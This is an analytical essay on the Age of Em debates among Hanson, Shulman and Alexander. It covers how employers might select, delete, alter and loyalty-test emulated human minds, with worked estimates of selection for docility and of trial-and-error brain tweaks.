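Employers could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways and test the results. They would use the best copy as the template for the next generation, delete the rest, and repeat. They could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive.

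Employers could select for loyalty in the same way, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of an em's software. They would then replace each copy after a limited time, before experience could change its values. As with rare breakdowns, employers would have to test thousands of copies. Even if 3,000 copies all resisted a temptation, a clan of a million could still contain nearly a thousand traitors. The ems might also behave well because they suspected a test, which would make the results less reliable. Hanson thinks such suspicions would make ems especially loyal in unusual situations, so they might also keep ems loyal in a real crisis.

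These methods all work best with ems who accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he expects such groups to dominate an unregulated market. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest lead in productivity would let a superorganism outbid everyone else for computers. Ems who insisted on staying alive could then no longer afford the computers they run on.

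Shulman doesn't think self-sacrifice among emulated minds (ems) would require strange new motives, because some people already think they could survive as a copy and some soldiers die for a cause. An em who cared only about her own future selves would still have a reason to encourage self-sacrifice. If she planned to make two copies and cared equally about both, she would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

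A country could ban these practices, but Shulman thinks it would risk falling behind countries that allowed them, particularly if those countries' economies doubled every few weeks. He expects superorganisms to predominate unless some form of world government can control the competition.

If he is right, the current template would be an excellent guide to how its copies behave, but the original human might be a poor guide to how the template or its copies behave.

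### Ten rounds of selection

The more repeated selection could change an emulated mind, the less reliably the original person's behavior would predict its behavior. Suppose the lawyer's employer wants more docile emulated minds. In each round, it makes 1,000 copies, gives each a year of different experiences and training, tests them for docility, and uses the highest scorer as the template for the next round.

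We need three assumptions:

- After a year, the lasting differences in docility between copies have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, measured in human standard deviations.
- The test is imperfect, with a correlation $r$ of 0.5 between a copy's score and its lasting difference from the others.
- A fraction $p$ of the docility gained in earlier rounds survives another year of experience.

The highest of 1,000 scores is on average $i = 3.24$ standard deviations above the mean score. If $D_t$ is the total change after $t$ rounds, then on average

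$$D_t = p\,D_{t-1} + i\,r\,\sigma ,$$

so each round adds 3.24 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.32 standard deviations, to whatever survives from before.

| Share of earlier gains that survives each round | Change after ten rounds, in standard deviations | Humans less docile than the new template, if the lawyer was average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 74% |

At a thousand times human speed, the ten rounds would take less than four days. They would use 10,000 years of em time, which is 1% of the total that a clan of a million ems experiences in one subjective year.

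The result depends much more on how well the changes last than on how many copies the employer tests. Testing a million copies in each round instead of 1,000 would increase the gain by only half. Nobody knows what $p$ would be, and assuming that each round produces as much variation as the last probably overestimates later variation, because there may be a limit to how much an adult mind can change. But the employer could also make the gains last by running each copy for less time, so that it has less time to lose them. A saved state preserves whichever version the employer chose to save, even one far from the clan's original.

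Selection would also change traits that nobody was testing. Each new template is a single copy, with whatever other habits it happened to pick up. If those habits lasted, a trait unrelated to docility would typically drift by about 0.6 standard deviations over the ten rounds, in an unpredictable direction.

How long trained docility lasts affects the dispute about docile workers. An employer who looked for extreme docility among living humans would have to give up a lot of talent, but one who could train it into the best lawyer available might not have to. If the gains last, employers could get Caplan's docile ems with less loss of talent, which makes such ems more likely, unless docility itself makes a lawyer worse at her job. If half of each gain fades, ten rounds of training would make her only mildly more docile.

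### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman imagines a mind's values as something like a small file that engineers could keep the same in every copy while the rest of the mind learned. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of the mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every difference could be expensive.

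Shulman's plan doesn't require values to be separable from other learning, though, because deleting a copy removes everything it has learned, including any new values. Hanson's point better describes a drawback of the plan. If an employer can't keep the lessons without the changes in outlook, it has to accept both or lose both.

His second objection is that one template would adapt poorly to many jobs. It might be hard to merge what copies learned from different tasks into a single mind. The em who was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist, and a group that relied on her would innovate less. This is a strong objection to a superorganism that tries to do everything, but an employer could keep one template for leases and another for divorces.

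Hanson also argues that evolution has already made humans good at belonging to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks ems could get most of the benefits Shulman describes from property rights, contracts and trade. Before copying, an em could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to keep running. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than producing devotion to a group would require. A clan would need property rights anyway to protect its members from other clans, so it could apply them among its own members with little extra effort.

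Contracts are a good substitute for devotion when a court can check whether each side did what it agreed to do, but they are less useful when an employer needs a spur (a copy made for a short task) to work hard in its last ten minutes.

A reader of the post added that shared values aren't enough, since a clan whose members all put themselves first would make a very poor superorganism.

Hanson conceded that all the workers doing some range of tasks would probably be "copies of the same intensely trained em" and would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he disputed that this would lead to much more unity on a larger scale. Forecasts about behaviour can fail even if no superorganism ever controls more than one profession. In the summary of his book, Hanson expects ems to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, which is what Shulman's method of training many and copying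 the best would produce. Shulman and Hanson disagree about how large and how selfless groups of ems would be, but both expect employers to train and select ems in ways that would make them less like their originals.

### Drugs, tweaks and Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander thought competition would change ems far more than Hanson predicted in his book. Doctors can already reduce sex drive with some antidepressants and sharpen concentration with stimulants. Programmers could give an em the equivalent of these drugs without worrying about its heart or liver, apply them to one part of the brain, and go back to a saved copy if anything went wrong. Employers might also control their workers' reward centres so that nothing felt as good as their work. In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, Alexander expected ems to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman" and unable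 to fall in love.

Hanson replied that rest breaks, wandering minds and friendships at work are useful, and that our mental habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete. He therefore thinks it makes more sense to repair and repurpose these habits than to throw them out.

A study of stimulants partly supports him. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy adults either a placebo or one of three prescription stimulants and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, people spent longer on the problems and made more moves, but the quality of their moves fell. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Employers who copied the best workers would lose the most from such a tweak. But a pill affects the whole brain, whereas employers could try thousands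 of narrower changes and keep only those that helped.

Hanson's reply also fits long-lived ems better than spurs. A manager needs friends and time to think about what might go wrong next year. A spur that lives for an hour to read one lease has little need to handle office politics, and a drug that would ruin a mind within a month might not harm it in an hour. An employer could therefore leave the long-lived lawyer as she is and alter only her spurs. Since Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, most ems at any moment could be heavily altered even if every clan kept an unaltered version.

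The two writers disagree less than their language suggests. Hanson expects tweaks that weaken some human inclinations, and he limits his reply to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. He assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would be useful, but he imagines a stage at which 1,000 are available, so more change is possible than this assumption seems to allow. Suppose a clan adopted 100 tweaks, each of which shifted its sociability by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the shifts were in random directions, the total would typically be about 1 standard deviation. If employers chose tweaks to make workers less sociable, the total could be as much as 10, far outside the human range.

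Hanson also allows that tweaks might as much as double an em's IQ before the returns diminish, and thinks this would have little effect on his analysis, according to a review of his book on the blog Bayesian Investor. But an IQ of 200 is nearly 7 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is about one person in 80 billion. We have no good evidence about the friendships or politics of such people, let alone a society of them.

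### Changing a brain without understanding it

Alexander, Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about how much useful change employers could make to a brain that nobody understands. Hanson thinks they could make little. In a passage reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compares brains to cities and ecosystems, which work well more because of their many capable parts than because of their overall design. There may be no simple part that engineers could replace to get a better worker. When Tom West, another reader of Caplan's review, suggested keeping an em's intellect but removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no "self-awareness" part that engineers could remove while keeping the rest working.

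In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) defended this view against Rafal Smigrodzki, who argued that the brain is made of separate modules and builds itself from a fairly small number of principles. As evidence, Smigrodzki pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software whose programmers left no readable version of the code. Reorganising such programs is very hard and has only limited success. Hanson said that one limb example doesn't show that brains are any more modular than most software.

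Hanson is right that being able to bypass a part of the brain doesn't mean anyone could redesign it. But West also pointed out that the makers of ems would have an unlimited supply of brains to experiment on. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, agreed that the brain looks like badly tangled code, but argued that if evolution can improve it by trying variations, so can we. Experimenters would also have advantages that evolution lacks. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists some of them, such as repeating a run exactly and testing an altered component against an unaltered one.

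The value of blind trial and error depends on how rare helpful changes are. Suppose one random change in 10,000 raises output, and by only 1%. If a copy's output typically varies by 10% from day to day, an employer would need to compare about 1,600 altered copies with as many unaltered ones for a day to have an 80% chance of noticing the improvement. Testing 10,000 changes would use about 44,000 years of em time. With the improvement, a clan of a million would make up that time in less than four and a half of its own years, or under two days on the calendar. But if only one change in a billion helped, making up the time would take the clan about 440,000 of its own years, and the em era would end long before then.

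People have often found useful changes to minds without knowing why they worked. In 1949 the psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania, and doctors still prescribe it without fully understanding how it works. Breeders have changed animals' temperaments without any theory of the brain. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred only the tamest foxes in each generation. Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups were eager for human contact by the tenth generation, and 35% by the twentieth.

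These cases suggest that guided trial and error succeeds far more often than once in a billion tries, at least for changing temperament. They are weaker evidence that it could improve the work of an already outstanding lawyer. Lithium brings sick people closer to normal, and the foxes became friendlier but not more skilled. The breeders could also combine the genes of many animals, some of them from farms that had probably already bred tamer foxes, while an employer would have only variants of one adult mind. Employers would therefore probably find it easier to change what an em wants than to make it much more capable, which counts against Hanson's forecasts about love and leisure but not those about wages.

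In his summary of the book, Hanson expects the most deeply entrenched features of human nature to last longest, including those that support social life and those we share with most other mammals. An employer could probably dull the lawyer's love of painting without changing much else, but tampering with her ability to read other people's moods might leave her unable to negotiate a lease. Forecasts that ems will care what their colleagues think of them should therefore hold for longer than forecasts about their taste in art.
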